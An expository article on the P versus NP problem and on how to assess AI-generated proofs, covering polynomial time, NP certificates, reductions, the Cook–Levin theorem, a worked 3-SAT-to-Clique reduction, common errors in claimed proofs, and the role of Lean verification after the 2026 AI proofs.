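# Can AI Be Trusted on Hard Open Problems? P versus NP as a Test of Machine-Generated Proofs

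## The P versus NP question and what a machine-made proof is

The P versus NP problem, the best-known open question in theoretical computer science, asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most specialists think the answer is no, but nobody has proved it either way. The question drew new attention in late 2026, when AI systems began to settle problems of similar standing. In September, Scientific American reported that an internal OpenAI model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up", giving a fluid infinite speed at some point. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, that he had found with the company's model Claude. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities'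 *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a program can check, and Mathlib is its main library of mathematics. P versus NP was still open in early December. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow now ranks it as the biggest open problem in mathematics.

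### Finding against checking

Fortnow explains P versus NP through the task of finding 300 users of a social network who are all friends with each other. Given a list of 300 names, a computer can check all 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs in a fraction of a second. Without a list, the obvious method is to try every possible group of 300, but even in a network of only 600 people, the number of such groups has 180 digits. Building up from smaller groups can also fail, because a set of twenty mutual friends may not belong to any group of 300 mutual friends, even when such a group exists elsewhere in the network.

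Theorists express this mathematically as a *decision problem*, a question with a yes-or-no answer for each input. Here the input is a network, and the question is whether it contains a large enough group of mutual friends. The required group size has to grow with the network. If it stayed at 300, there would be fewer than n³⁰⁰ groups to try among n people. That is a fixed power of n, so trying them all would count as fast by the definitions below, though it would be wildly impractical. The standard form, which *The P versus NP Problem* (Cook, 2022) lists among the classic hard cases, asks whether half of the members are all friends with each other. For a network of 600 people, that is a group of 300.

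Theorists measure running time against *input length*, the number of symbols needed to write the input down. Describing a network of people takes one yes-or-no entry per pair, or 4,950 entries for 100 people. Counting people instead of entries does little harm here, since the number of entries is roughly half the square of the number of people. But a whole number's value is enormous compared with its length. A 100-digit number has length 100 and a value near 10¹⁰⁰, so a method that tries every possible divisor in turn is hopelessly slow relative to input length.

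An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n⁵. Cook's exact definition requires a number k such that the machine finishes within nᵏ + k steps on every input of length n. *Exponential time* grows like 2ⁿ, so each extra unit of length doubles the work. Exhaustive search tends to take exponential time because, for example, one can form 2ⁿ groups of all sizes from n people. The times below assume a computer that performs a billion steps a second.

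| n | n³ steps | Time | 2ⁿ steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | a millionth of a second | 1,024 | a millionth of a second |
| 50 | 125,000 | about a ten-thousandth of a second | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | a thousandth of a second | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

Faster hardware helps little with the running times in the last column. A machine a thousand times faster lets the n³ algorithm handle inputs ten times as long in the same time, while the 2ⁿ algorithm can handle inputs only about ten units longer. Many running times fall between these two kinds of growth. For example, 2 to the power √n is only 1,024 steps at n = 100, far below n³, but it overtakes n³ before n reaches 900 and eventually exceeds every other fixed power of n. An algorithm can therefore be much faster than exhaustive search and still not run in polynomial time.

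One reason to draw the line at polynomial time is that it generally stays in the same place across different models of computer. The formal definitions use the Turing machine, Alan Turing's 1936 model of a computer with a tape and a finite program. Cook notes that it can generally imitate more efficient models with the running time squared or cubed, and a polynomial squared or cubed is still a polynomial. But a polynomial-time program can still be impractical. For example, one that needs n¹⁰⁰ steps could never finish even at n = 10.

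### P, NP and certificates

*P* is the class of decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. *NP* is the class of decision problems whose yes-answers have short certificates that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. A *certificate* is a piece of evidence for a yes-answer, and in the example it is the list of names. (The letters stand for "nondeterministic polynomial time", after an older definition. They do not stand for "not polynomial".)

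Written out, a problem L belongs to NP if there are a number k and a polynomial-time checking procedure R such that, for every input w,

w is a yes-input exactly when there is some y, of length at most |w|ᵏ, for which R(w, y) holds.

Here |w| is the length of w. For the friends problem, w is the network, y is a list of members, and R checks that the list names half of the network without repetition and that every two people on it are friends. "Exactly when" means that at least one list passes if the network contains such a group, and no list passes if it doesn't. The definition does not require any certificate for a no-answer, and there may be no better way to show that a network has no such group than a very long search.

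Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker that can solve the problem can ignore the certificate. The open question is whether every problem in NP is also in P. Cook gives an example of why we shouldn't read too much into the lack of a known fast algorithm. Deciding whether a number is composite is in NP, with a divisor as the certificate, but for a long time nobody knew whether it was in P. Mathematicians eventually proved that it is. Their method answers the yes-or-no question without producing a divisor, and finding one is still hard, as far as anyone knows.

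For the friends problem, a fast way to determine whether a group exists also gives a fast way to find one. Suppose a fast algorithm could determine whether a network contains a group of a given size. If the answer is yes, we can remove one person and run the algorithm again for the same size. If the answer is still yes, we leave that person out permanently, and if it changes to no, we put them back. After we have done this once for each person, only the members of one such group remain. The search needs only one further run per person, so it is also fast. The friends problem is also *NP-complete*, which means that every problem in NP can be translated into it, and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would prove P = NP.

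### Where the question came from

The first known version of the question was about machines that look for proofs. On 20 March 1956, the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann about a machine that receives a logical formula F and a number n and decides whether F has a proof n symbols long. He asked how fast the number of steps must grow with n, for the best possible machine and the hardest formula. If it grew only in proportion to n or n², Gödel thought the consequences would be of the greatest importance, because a machine could then take over the mathematician's mental work on yes-or-no questions. He also asked, in the translation that *godels lost letter* (2009) reproduces, how far one can in general improve on "simple exhaustive search" in finite combinatorial problems.

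The letter did not influence the work that followed because it was unknown until its rediscovery, which Computational Complexity's *Kurt Gödel (1906-1978)* (2006) dates to 1988. Urquhart (2010), in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory*, writes that it contains what can be seen as the first formulation of P versus NP. Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds introduced polynomial time in the 1960s, and Stephen Cook set out the theory of NP-completeness in 1971. Cook conjectured from the start that P and NP differ. He told the student newspaper The Varsity, in *Is it easier to check if a problem’s solution is true* (2010), that he spent some time on the question early on, did not get very far, and then treated it as an open problem. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, made it one of the Millennium Prize Problems, offering a million dollars for each solution, and Cook wrote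 the official statement.

Gödel's version fits the later definition closely. Take as input a formula together with a row of n marks that sets the permitted length of the proof. A certificate is then a proof of that length, and the checking procedure is a program that goes through the proof line by line. This is a problem in NP. If P = NP, Cook points out, a computer could find a formal proof of any theorem that has one of reasonable length, possibly including the other prize problems. (With an n¹⁰⁰ algorithm, of course, it could do so only in principle.)

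It does not follow that the AI proofs of 2026 are evidence for P = NP, because a polynomial-time algorithm has to succeed on every input, including the hardest, and an AI system that proves one hard theorem has succeeded on only one. The asymmetry in Gödel's question still applies to these proofs, since finding a proof may take months of work or luck, while checking it can be mechanical if the proof is in the right form.

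### Forms of machine-made proof

The form in which a machine delivers its proof matters. The most familiar form is a *natural-language proof*, written in words and ordinary notation like the proofs in mathematics journals. A language model, a system trained to produce text, can write one directly. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) described how a member of staff asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. The attempt failed, but along the way Claude improved a longstanding bound on the fraction of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function that lie where the hypothesis puts them. Claude wrote the result up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist validate it. Two of the company's mathematicians then examined the work, and Anthropic also had Claude and another member of staff produce a Lean version. That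 order of events seems sensible, because a model can write a false step as fluently as a true one, so a reader has to test every step, including those that the text passes over as routine.

A proof can also come from a system of cooperating *agents*, copies of one or more models that work on their own for long stretches. Some agents may propose intermediate results while others look for errors in the drafts or assemble the pieces. This can catch mistakes that a single pass would miss. But agents built on the same model are likely to share its blind spots, so agreement among ten of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent referees. It helps if one component is not a language model. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) summarises a system built by George Tsoukalas and colleagues in which language models propose the strategy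 and Lean verifies each step. The system solved nine of the many open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind.

The third form is the *formal proof*, which spells out every inference in a formal language so that a program can check it. Alpöge released the Riemann proof only in this form, as about 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. In it, Terence Tao places the proof at the far end of a range that begins with proofs people can read. A formal proof can pass its check while a text that explains it to human readers is still unfinished. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein checked the Lean files himself and found no errors. But the human-readable guide he was writing with the help of AI models was still a working draft at 265 pages, and it rested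 on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

The human contribution to a proof in any of these forms can be large or small. Torres cites *Quanta Magazine*'s comparison of Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. The amount of human help matters for assigning credit and for forecasting what AI will do next, but it doesn't affect whether a proof is correct.

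### Truth, validity and say-so

A system's claim to have proved P ≠ NP raises three questions: whether the theorem is true, whether the proof is valid, and whether the claim itself is evidence for either. People tend to ask only whether the system is right, which does not distinguish among them.

A valid proof establishes its theorem, but a theorem can be true even when a proof offered for it is invalid. In September 2018 Michael Atiyah, one of the most honoured mathematicians of his generation, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis at a meeting in Heidelberg. It relied on a function with certain properties, and within days many mathematicians had concluded that no such function can exist (The Aperiodical, 2018). The proof was invalid, although the hypothesis was true, as the 2026 proof established. Something similar happened on the day of Alpöge's release, when a 940-page draft proof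 by a human mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, also became public. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Masullo himself said the draft was far from ready.

The distinction between a true conclusion and a valid proof is especially useful for P versus NP because a large majority of experts believe that P ≠ NP. If P ≠ NP is probably true, then even a worthless proof of it probably has a true conclusion, so the plausibility of the conclusion is no evidence that the argument is valid. Likewise, a fatal error in the proof is no reason to believe that P = NP.

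The announcement is evidence only if the system is more likely to make it when the proof is sound than when it is faulty. If a model declares success after 90 in every 100 sound proofs and 90 in every 100 faulty ones, its declaration is no evidence that a proof is sound, however confident the wording. If it declared success after only nine in every 100 faulty ones, the same declaration would multiply the odds in favour of the proof by ten. Readers have to judge which kind of model they are dealing with from its track record, because the text of the proof doesn't show it.

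A claim that a proof has been checked in Lean can itself be mere say-so when it comes from the person who made the proof. *Lean Formalization of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Logan, 2025), a forum post from April 2025, announced a Lean proof of the hypothesis and reported that it compiled in full and contained no "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step in Lean. Sixteen months later, Anthropic still counted the hypothesis among the famous unsolved problems of mathematics. Other people must be able to repeat the check on the same files. Once they have done so, it hardly matters who or what wrote the proof, just as a list of 300 mutual friends is equally good whether it came from an expert or a lucky guess. Some mathematicians already work by this rule. According to a September post on Computational Complexity (2026), Tristan Buckmaster held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it.

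## How reductions tie thousands of problems to one

A fast algorithm for the friends problem would prove P = NP, because every problem in NP has a fast translation, called a *reduction*, into it. Reductions let someone trying to settle P versus NP work on a single problem, but a claimed proof can also go wrong in the reduction.

### Translating one problem into another

Let A and B be decision problems. A *polynomial-time reduction* from A to B is a function f, computable in polynomial time, such that for every input x,

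x ∈ A if and only if f(x) ∈ B.

Here x ∈ A means that x is a yes-input of A. The condition requires f to send yes-inputs of A to yes-inputs of B, and no-inputs of A to no-inputs of B. The algorithm for f only rewrites the question. It doesn't determine whether the answer is yes or look for a certificate, as lecture notes from the University of Washington point out about the example worked below.

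If A reduces to B and B has a polynomial-time algorithm, then A has one too. We compute f(x), run the algorithm for B on the result and return its answer. The total time stays polynomial because a machine writes at most one symbol per step, so f(x) can't be longer than the number of steps taken to compute it. For example, if f takes n² steps and the algorithm for B takes n³, the whole procedure takes at most n² + (n²)³ = n² + n⁶ steps.

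Reductions compose for the same reason. Suppose f reduces A to B and g reduces B to C. Then x ∈ A if and only if f(x) ∈ B, which holds if and only if g(f(x)) ∈ C, so computing f and then g is a reduction from A to C. Its running time is polynomial because (nᶜ)ᵈ = nᶜᵈ (Arora and Barak, *Computational Complexity*, 2007). But the number of reductions in the chain must be fixed in advance. If a procedure doubles the length of its input and we repeat it n times, the output is 2ⁿ times as long as the input, even though each step is fast.

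Richard Karp introduced this definition in 1972. Cook's 1971 paper used a looser one, in which an algorithm for A may call a procedure for B many times. Under either definition, a fast algorithm for B gives a fast algorithm for A. Leonid Levin, working independently in the Soviet Union, defined a similar notion for search problems and, according to Cook, gave six examples.

### The Cook–Levin theorem

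A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every problem in NP reduces to it. An artificial example is easy to construct. Its input is a checking procedure, a string w, a length limit and a step limit, and the question is whether some certificate of the permitted length makes the procedure accept w within the step limit. Any problem in NP reduces to this one because we can write down that problem's checking procedure and limits. But Arora and Barak consider the example of little use because its definition is so closely tied to Turing machines.

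*SAT* asks whether a logical formula is *satisfiable*, meaning that some assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true. *3-SAT* asks the same question about formulas that are an AND of *clauses*, each of which is an OR of three *literals* (variables or their negations). Both problems are in NP, with the assignment as the certificate, and the *Cook–Levin theorem* states that both are NP-complete.

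To prove it, we need a method that works for any problem A in NP and turns an input w into a formula that is satisfiable exactly when w has a certificate. The proof uses a variable for each bit of the certificate, plus variables that describe the checking procedure's run step by step. Without the extra variables, we could still build a correct formula by adding a clause to rule out each certificate that the procedure rejects, but with certificates of 100 bits this could take about 10³⁰ clauses.

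MIT's *NP-Complete Problems and the Cook-Levin Theorem* sets the run out as a table. Suppose the checking procedure is a Turing machine that takes at most T steps, where T is polynomial in the length of w. Each row shows the symbols on the tape at one moment, with a marker for the machine's current state just to the left of the cell it is reading. The next row shows the machine one step later. The machine can't move more than T cells in T steps, so a table of about T rows and T columns is large enough. If the machine stops early, we repeat its last row until the table is full.

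For every row i, column j and symbol s, the formula has a variable X(i, j, s), which is true if the cell in row i and column j contains s. The possible symbols are the tape symbols, the state markers and a boundary mark. Their number depends on the machine and not on w, so there are T² variables, up to a constant factor. Four groups of clauses ensure that the variables describe an accepting run.

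| Clauses | What they require | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | Each cell contains exactly one symbol | A fixed number per cell, so about T² |
| Start | The first row contains the start state, then w, then any string of 0s and 1s as the certificate | About T |
| Moves | Each row follows from the one above by one step of the machine | A fixed number per position, so about T² |
| End | The last row contains the accepting state | One long clause |

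The start clauses fix every cell of the first row except those that hold the certificate. For each of those cells there is a clause that permits either 0 or 1. (We can pad all certificates for inputs of a given length to the same length.)

A Turing machine changes its tape only next to where it is reading, so at most three cells differ from one row to the next. The move clauses therefore need to cover only the windows of the table that are two rows high and three columns wide. A window contains six symbols, so there is a fixed number of possible patterns, and the machine's program determines which are legal. For instance, 0 1 1 above 0 0 1 is illegal for every machine, because the middle symbol changes with no state marker nearby. For each illegal pattern and each position in the table, we add a clause requiring at least one of the six symbols to differ from the pattern. If the first row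 is correct and every window is legal, then each row is the correct successor of the one above it.

Some of these clauses have more than three literals, so reaching 3-SAT takes one more step. We can replace (a or b or c or d) with (a or b or u) and (not-u or c or d), where u is a new variable. If a or b is true, setting u to false satisfies both new clauses, and if c or d is true, setting u to true does. If all four are false, no value of u satisfies both. Repeating this splits any longer clause into clauses of three literals, and we can pad a shorter clause by repeating a literal.

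The resulting formula is satisfiable exactly when w has a certificate. If w has a certificate, we run the machine on w and the certificate, fill in the table and set the variables to match, which satisfies every clause. Conversely, any satisfying assignment describes a legal run that starts with w and ends in acceptance, and we can read the certificate off the first row.

A machine that runs for T = 10,000 steps needs a table of about 100 million cells, which is large but polynomial. The exact power of T depends on the construction. Hadzilacos (2025), in *The Cook-Levin Theorem*, uses separate variables for the machine's state, its position and the tape contents, and produces a formula with length proportional to T³. Arora and Barak describe a version with a shorter formula, of length about T log T. Any of these constructions is enough to prove the theorem.

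### A reduction from 3-SAT to Clique

We can show that another problem in NP is NP-complete by reducing 3-SAT to it, because we can compose that reduction with the Cook–Levin one. The friends problem, which theorists call *Clique*, is a good example. The network is a *graph*, people are *vertices*, friendships are *edges*, and a group of mutual friends is a clique. The input is a graph and a number k, and the question is whether the graph contains a clique of k vertices.

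Take the formula

(x or y or z) and (not-x or y or not-z) and (x or not-y or z).

We create one vertex for each literal in each clause, which makes nine vertices. Then we draw an edge between two vertices if their literals come from different clauses and don't contradict each other. Two literals contradict each other only if one is the negation of the other, like x and not-x. Finally, we set k = 3, the number of clauses.

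| Clauses | Pairs of literals | Contradictory pairs | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 9 | x with not-x; z with not-z | 7 |
| 1 and 3 | 9 | y with not-y | 8 |
| 2 and 3 | 9 | not-x with x; y with not-y; not-z with z | 6 |
| Total | 27 | 6 | 21 |

One 3-clique in this graph consists of x from the first clause, y from the second and x from the third. All three come from different clauses, and none contradicts another. To read the clique as an assignment, we make x and y true. Since z isn't in the clique, we can give it either value. The first and third clauses are true because of x, and the second because of y. The graph has twelve 3-cliques, but only five of the eight possible assignments satisfy the formula. Different cliques can give the same assignment, which is fine because a reduction only has to preserve the yes-or-no answer.

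The proof, which Eberly also sets out in *NP-Completeness*, has two directions. First, suppose some assignment satisfies a formula with m clauses. Every clause then contains at least one true literal, and we pick one from each. These m literals come from different clauses, and no two contradict each other, because a variable and its negation are never both true. So every two of their vertices share an edge, and the m vertices form a clique.

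Now suppose the graph has a clique of m vertices. There are no edges between literals of the same clause, so the clique contains at most one vertex from each clause. Since there are m clauses, it contains exactly one from each. No two of its literals contradict each other, so a single assignment can make all of them true. We give any remaining variables any values, and every clause then has a true literal.

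The construction is fast, since the graph has only 3m vertices and we compare each pair once. We can adapt it to the version of the friends problem that asks whether half of the members are all friends with each other. We add m new people who are friends with everyone, including each other. This raises the size of the largest clique by m, so the network of 4m people has a group of 2m mutual friends exactly when the formula is satisfiable. In the example, the question becomes whether a network of 12 people contains a group of six mutual friends.

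### What one algorithm or one lower bound would prove

Suppose someone finds a polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem, such as Clique. Every problem in NP reduces to Clique, so every problem in NP would have a polynomial-time algorithm, and P would equal NP. For example, if the algorithm took N³ steps on inputs of length N, a 3-SAT formula with 100 clauses would become a graph of 300 vertices, described by 44,850 yes-or-no entries. Solving it would take about 9 × 10¹³ steps, or roughly 25 hours at a billion steps a second.

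Suppose instead that someone proves a *superpolynomial lower bound* for Clique, which means that no algorithm solves it in nᵏ steps for any fixed k. Clique would then be a problem in NP but not in P, so P ≠ NP. No other NP-complete problem would have a polynomial-time algorithm either, since such an algorithm would give one for Clique. A proof that Clique needs at least n⁵ steps would be remarkable but would not settle the question, because n⁵ is polynomial.

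Either result could therefore come from any of thousands of problems. Karp showed in 1972 how common such problems are, with a list of 21 that included satisfiability. Karp (2010) recalled in a later introduction to that paper, *Reducibility Among Combinatorial Problems*, that most of the reductions were easy to find, but he was frustrated that he couldn't classify linear programming, graph isomorphism and primality. Linear programming and primality later turned out to be in P. A newer NP-complete problem is deciding whether the next player in the board game Settlers of Catan can win immediately from a given position. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book*, mention it among the contents of a new textbook.

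William Gasarch, a complexity theorist who writes the Computational Complexity blog with Fortnow, regards these connections as a reason to believe that P ≠ NP. He gives more weight to the fact that a fast algorithm for SAT would give one for all of NP than to the many failed attempts to find such an algorithm. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026), he contrasts this with 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether three numbers from a list of n integers add up to zero. Researchers had long believed that no algorithm could lower the exponent in its n² running time. They had connected 15 to 20 other problems to 3SUM, but had no counterpart of the Cook–Levin theorem to connect a whole class like NP. Anthropic then found an algorithm that takes about n^1.9992 steps. This supports Gasarch's view that failed attempts are weak evidence. His preferred argument is not a proof either,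 because it relies on the judgement that fast algorithms for all of NP are implausible.

OpenAI's new algorithm for 3-SAT, which Gasarch also discusses, solves formulas with n variables in time 2 to the power of a constant times n log log n / √(log n). This grows more slowly than every exponential function such as 1.01ⁿ but faster than every polynomial, so the algorithm doesn't prove P = NP. Reductions also don't automatically extend the speedup to every other problem in NP. If a reduction turns an input of length n into a formula with n² variables, the running time for that formula can be far worse than 2ⁿ. A polynomial running time would stay polynomial after such an increase in length, but this smaller speedup may be lost.

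Reductions are now a routine part of research. Senellart and Gnatenko (2026), in *Descriptive Complexity in Lean*, found that 475 of 4,795 theoretical computer science papers from 2025 announced a new hardness or completeness result in the title or abstract. Researchers almost never check these results by computer. One obstacle is that a formal proof must show that the reduction runs in polynomial time, which is very laborious to prove using the steps of a Turing machine. Senellart and Gnatenko avoid most of this work with Fagin's theorem, which describes NP in terms of logic. A property belongs to NP exactly when it can be expressed by a sentence that begins "there are relations such that" and continues with a condition in first-order logic, which quantifies only over individual elements. Using this definition, they proved in Lean that all 21 of Karp's problems are NP-complete, along with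 the Cook–Levin theorem in its textbook form. These standard reductions are therefore safe to rely on, but a new proof may still use them incorrectly or add a faulty reduction of its own.

### Errors that sink claimed proofs

One common mistake is to reduce in the wrong direction. If A reduces to B, a fast algorithm for B gives one for A, and a lower bound for A gives one for B, as Princeton University's *Intractability I* sets out. Neither inference works the other way round. For example, we can reduce the problem of whether a number is even to 3-SAT by looking at the last digit and writing down a satisfiable formula if it is even and an unsatisfiable one if it is odd. This reduction is valid, but it doesn't show that evenness is hard to recognise or that 3-SAT is easy. A proof of P = NP has to reduce 3-SAT, or another NP-complete problem, *to* the problem that its algorithm solves. A proof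 of P ≠ NP that starts from a lower bound for some other problem has to reduce that problem to one in NP. Reducing 3-SAT to chess on an n × n board, which provably has no polynomial-time algorithm, doesn't show that 3-SAT is hard, because easy problems reduce to chess as well.

A reduction can also fail because its author has proved only half of the "if and only if". Arora and Barak show how to turn clauses into inequalities, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause (x or not-y or z), for example, becomes

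x + (1 − y) + z ≥ 1.

If the variables can only be 0 or 1, this is a correct reduction from 3-SAT, but the resulting problem, 0/1 integer programming, is itself NP-complete. If we allow fractions between 0 and 1, we get a linear programming problem, which has a polynomial-time algorithm. Every satisfiable formula still produces inequalities that have a solution, so one direction of the proof still holds. But every unsatisfiable formula does too, since setting all variables to ½ makes the left-hand side of each inequality equal to 3/2. For example, we can form eight clauses from x, y and z by negating some, all or none of them. Any assignment makes one of these clauses false, yet the inequalities have a solution. The algorithm would answer yes to every 3-SAT formula, and its author would not notice the error if all the test formulas were satisfiable.

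Arora and Barak describe a similar error, in which students offer an assignment that makes a formula false as a certificate that the formula is unsatisfiable. Every unsatisfiable formula has such an assignment, but so do many satisfiable ones. For example, the formula that consists only of x is false when x is false, but setting x to true satisfies it.

Other attempts preserve the answer but produce exponentially long output. One way to test whether a 3-SAT formula is satisfiable is to multiply it out, as in algebra. The result is an OR of combinations, each with one literal from every clause, and the formula is satisfiable exactly when some combination contains no contradiction. The three-clause formula above gives 27 combinations, of which 12 are free of contradictions and correspond to the 12 cliques in the graph. Each combination is quick to check, but m clauses give 3ᵐ of them, which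 is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ for 100 clauses. Eberly notes that a similar explosion can occur when we rewrite an arbitrary formula as an AND of clauses, because sometimes every equivalent formula of that form is exponentially long. The standard remedy is to introduce new variables, as in the Cook–Levin proof, and preserve only satisfiability. It therefore makes sense to calculate the length of a claimed reduction's output before checking anything else. Senellart and Gnatenko's library rules this error out by requiring each output element to be a fixed-length tuple of input elements with one of a fixed number of labels.

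Running times can be misleading if they depend on the size of numbers. *Subset sum* asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target T, and it is NP-complete when the numbers are written in decimal. A simple algorithm keeps a table of all totals from 0 to T and marks those it can reach. With the list 3, 5, 9 and the target 12, it first marks 0 and then 3. Using 5, it marks 5 and 8, and using 9, it marks 9 and 12, so the answer is yes. For n numbers this takes about n × T steps, which looks polynomial, but T can be exponentially large in its number of digits. With 100 numbers of 50 digits each, the input is about 5,000 digits long, but the table may need 10⁵⁰ entries.

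The algorithm would run in polynomial time if we wrote every number as a row of tally marks, but this doesn't prove P = NP either. The usual reduction from 3-SAT to subset sum produces numbers with one digit for each variable and one for each clause. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses gives 500-digit numbers, which are too large to write as tally marks. The reduction and the algorithm are both correct, but they use different ways of writing numbers, so we can't combine them into a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT.

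Finally, an algorithm may work only in special cases, such as Clique with a fixed group size or on a restricted graph. If nobody in a network has more than ten friends, we can find the largest clique by checking every subset of each person's friends, which is at most 1,024 subsets per person. This algorithm is fast and correct, but it doesn't help with the graphs that come from 3-SAT, where a typical vertex has edges to nearly all the vertices of other clauses. Some special cases are still hard, as 3-SAT is a special case of SAT and is also NP-complete. A fast algorithm for a special case is enough to prove P = NP if some NP-complete problem reduces to that case.

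This error is harder to recognise when the author hasn't stated the restriction. For example, an algorithm might look for a large clique by starting with the person who has the most friends, then adding people one at a time who are friends with everyone already chosen. This may work on many networks, but it fails when one person has five friends who don't know each other and three other people are all friends with each other. The algorithm starts with the popular person, finds a group of two and misses the group of three. Successful tests are weak evidence against failures of this kind. Karp writes that such heuristic methods often find near-optimal solutions to hard optimisation problems, and that their success in practice "remains a mystery". In the 1970s he analysed simple heuristics on random inputs, but he couldn't show that those inputs resembled the ones that arise in practice. An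 algorithm can therefore perform well on every input its author tries and still fail on the formulas a reduction produces.

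## What would settle P versus NP, and what would not

Because 3-SAT is NP-complete, we can write both possible answers as statements about programs that try to solve it.

P = NP means that there are a program M and a number k such that, for every formula w, M answers correctly within |w|ᵏ + k steps.

P ≠ NP means that for every program M and every number k, there is a Boolean formula w on which M either answers wrongly whether w is satisfiable or takes more than |w|ᵏ + k steps, where |w| is the length of w.

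Exactly one of P = NP and P ≠ NP is true. Testing can't prove either, because a proof of P = NP has to cover all formulas and a proof of P ≠ NP has to cover all programs.

### Proving P = NP

The direct way to prove P = NP is to present an algorithm for an NP-complete problem, with proofs that it answers correctly on every input and that its running time stays below a fixed power of the input length. Both proofs are necessary. Exhaustive search with clever shortcuts, for example, is easy to prove correct, but usually nobody can show that the shortcuts keep the running time within such a bound on every input. If the algorithm declares a formula satisfiable, it can print a satisfying assignment for us to check. If it wrongly declares a formula unsatisfiable, nothing in its output reveals the mistake, so the proof of correctness matters most when the answer is "unsatisfiable".

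The definition of P also excludes random choices and quantum hardware, so a fast algorithm for 3-SAT that needed either would be a major result but would not by itself prove P = NP.

A proof could also be *non-constructive*, showing that a fast algorithm exists without identifying it. This has happened for other problems. Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour proved that if a property of graphs is preserved by deleting edges, deleting vertices and merging neighbouring vertices, then a finite list of forbidden graphs characterises it. We can test for each forbidden graph in polynomial time, so the property is in P. But the theorem doesn't identify the graphs on the list.

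Even a non-constructive proof of P = NP would give us an explicit algorithm, through a method that Levin published in 1973. His *universal search* works because we can list all programs in order of length and check any assignment quickly. In round t, we run the first t programs on the formula for t steps each, and stop if any of them has printed a satisfying assignment. Suppose that, without our knowing it, program number 1,000 finds an assignment within n² steps whenever a formula of length n has one. For n above 32, n² is greater than 1,000, so the search succeeds by round n². Each round takes at most n² × n² steps, so the total is at most about n⁶, plus the time for checking assignments.

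This procedure never stops on an unsatisfiable formula, because no assignment ever passes the check. To fix that, we list pairs of a program and a time limit of the form nᵏ + k. Given a formula of length n, we test the pairs in order on every formula of length up to log₂ n. There are only about 2n of those, and they are short enough for exhaustive search to supply the right answers. We then take the first pair that passes every test, run it on the original formula, and answer no if it fails to produce a satisfying assignment. If P = NP, some pair on the list always works, and each pair before the first such pair fails on some formula. Once n is large enough for the tests to include all those failures, the procedure always picks the pair that works. It therefore runs in polynomial time and makes only finitely many mistakes.

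Anyone can write this program today. If P = NP, it already solves 3-SAT in polynomial time, apart from those finitely many mistakes, but we don't know it. It would still be useless in practice. Levin's more efficient version gives each program a share of the running time that halves with every extra bit of its length, so a good program of 1,000 bits would run about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, times slower than on its own.

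### Proving P ≠ NP

A proof that P ≠ NP has to cover every efficient algorithm, including those nobody has written. Finding a formula that defeats each known algorithm isn't enough, because we can add a line to the program that gives the right answer for that formula, and the repaired program then needs a new counterexample. Fortnow gives neural networks as an example on the blog Computational Complexity. A proof would have to show that every possible setting of a network's weights fails on a problem like Clique, and do the same for infinitely many other efficient algorithms. He thinks there are no good approaches to this. A reader replied in the comments that the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, once looked hopeless for the same reason, since a proof had to exclude every possible arrangement. Mathematicians eventually proved it, so a statement about all possible cases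 can be provable, but arrangements of spheres have a geometry that programs in general lack.

Levin's search suggests one way to prove P ≠ NP, which is to show that a specific program, the combined procedure above, takes more than polynomial time or keeps making mistakes. But that program runs all the others, so analysing it is no easier than analysing them.

Many researchers try to prove a result about circuits that is stronger than P ≠ NP. A *Boolean circuit* is a fixed network of AND, OR and NOT gates that handles inputs of a single length. Any polynomial-time algorithm yields a polynomial-size circuit for each length, so a superpolynomial lower bound on circuits for 3-SAT would prove P ≠ NP. It would also rule out polynomial-size circuits that have nothing in common from one length to the next, even if no single program could generate them all. Circuits have the advantage of being finite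 objects whose gates we can count.

P ≠ NP requires only that every fast program fail on some formula. A proof would therefore not have to name a hard formula, and it would not show that typical formulas are hard or that any encryption scheme is secure.

### Independence from the axioms

Mathematicians can derive nearly all of their theorems from a standard list of axioms called *ZFC* (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice). A statement is *independent* of ZFC if the axioms can neither prove nor refute it. The best-known example is the continuum hypothesis, which concerns the possible sizes of infinite sets. If P versus NP were shown to be independent too, the search for a proof from the usual axioms would end. Someone could still settle the question by adding an axiom, but they would have to persuade others to accept it.

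Independence would not tell us whether P = NP, though it would settle some other conjectures. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it were false, some even number would not be such a sum, and a finite calculation would refute the conjecture. So proving that the axioms can't refute it would also prove it true. P versus NP has a more complicated form. If P ≠ NP, each program with a time limit fails on some formula, and a finite calculation can confirm each failure, but no finite calculation covers all programs. If P = NP, some program succeeds on every formula, but no finite calculation can confirm that it does.

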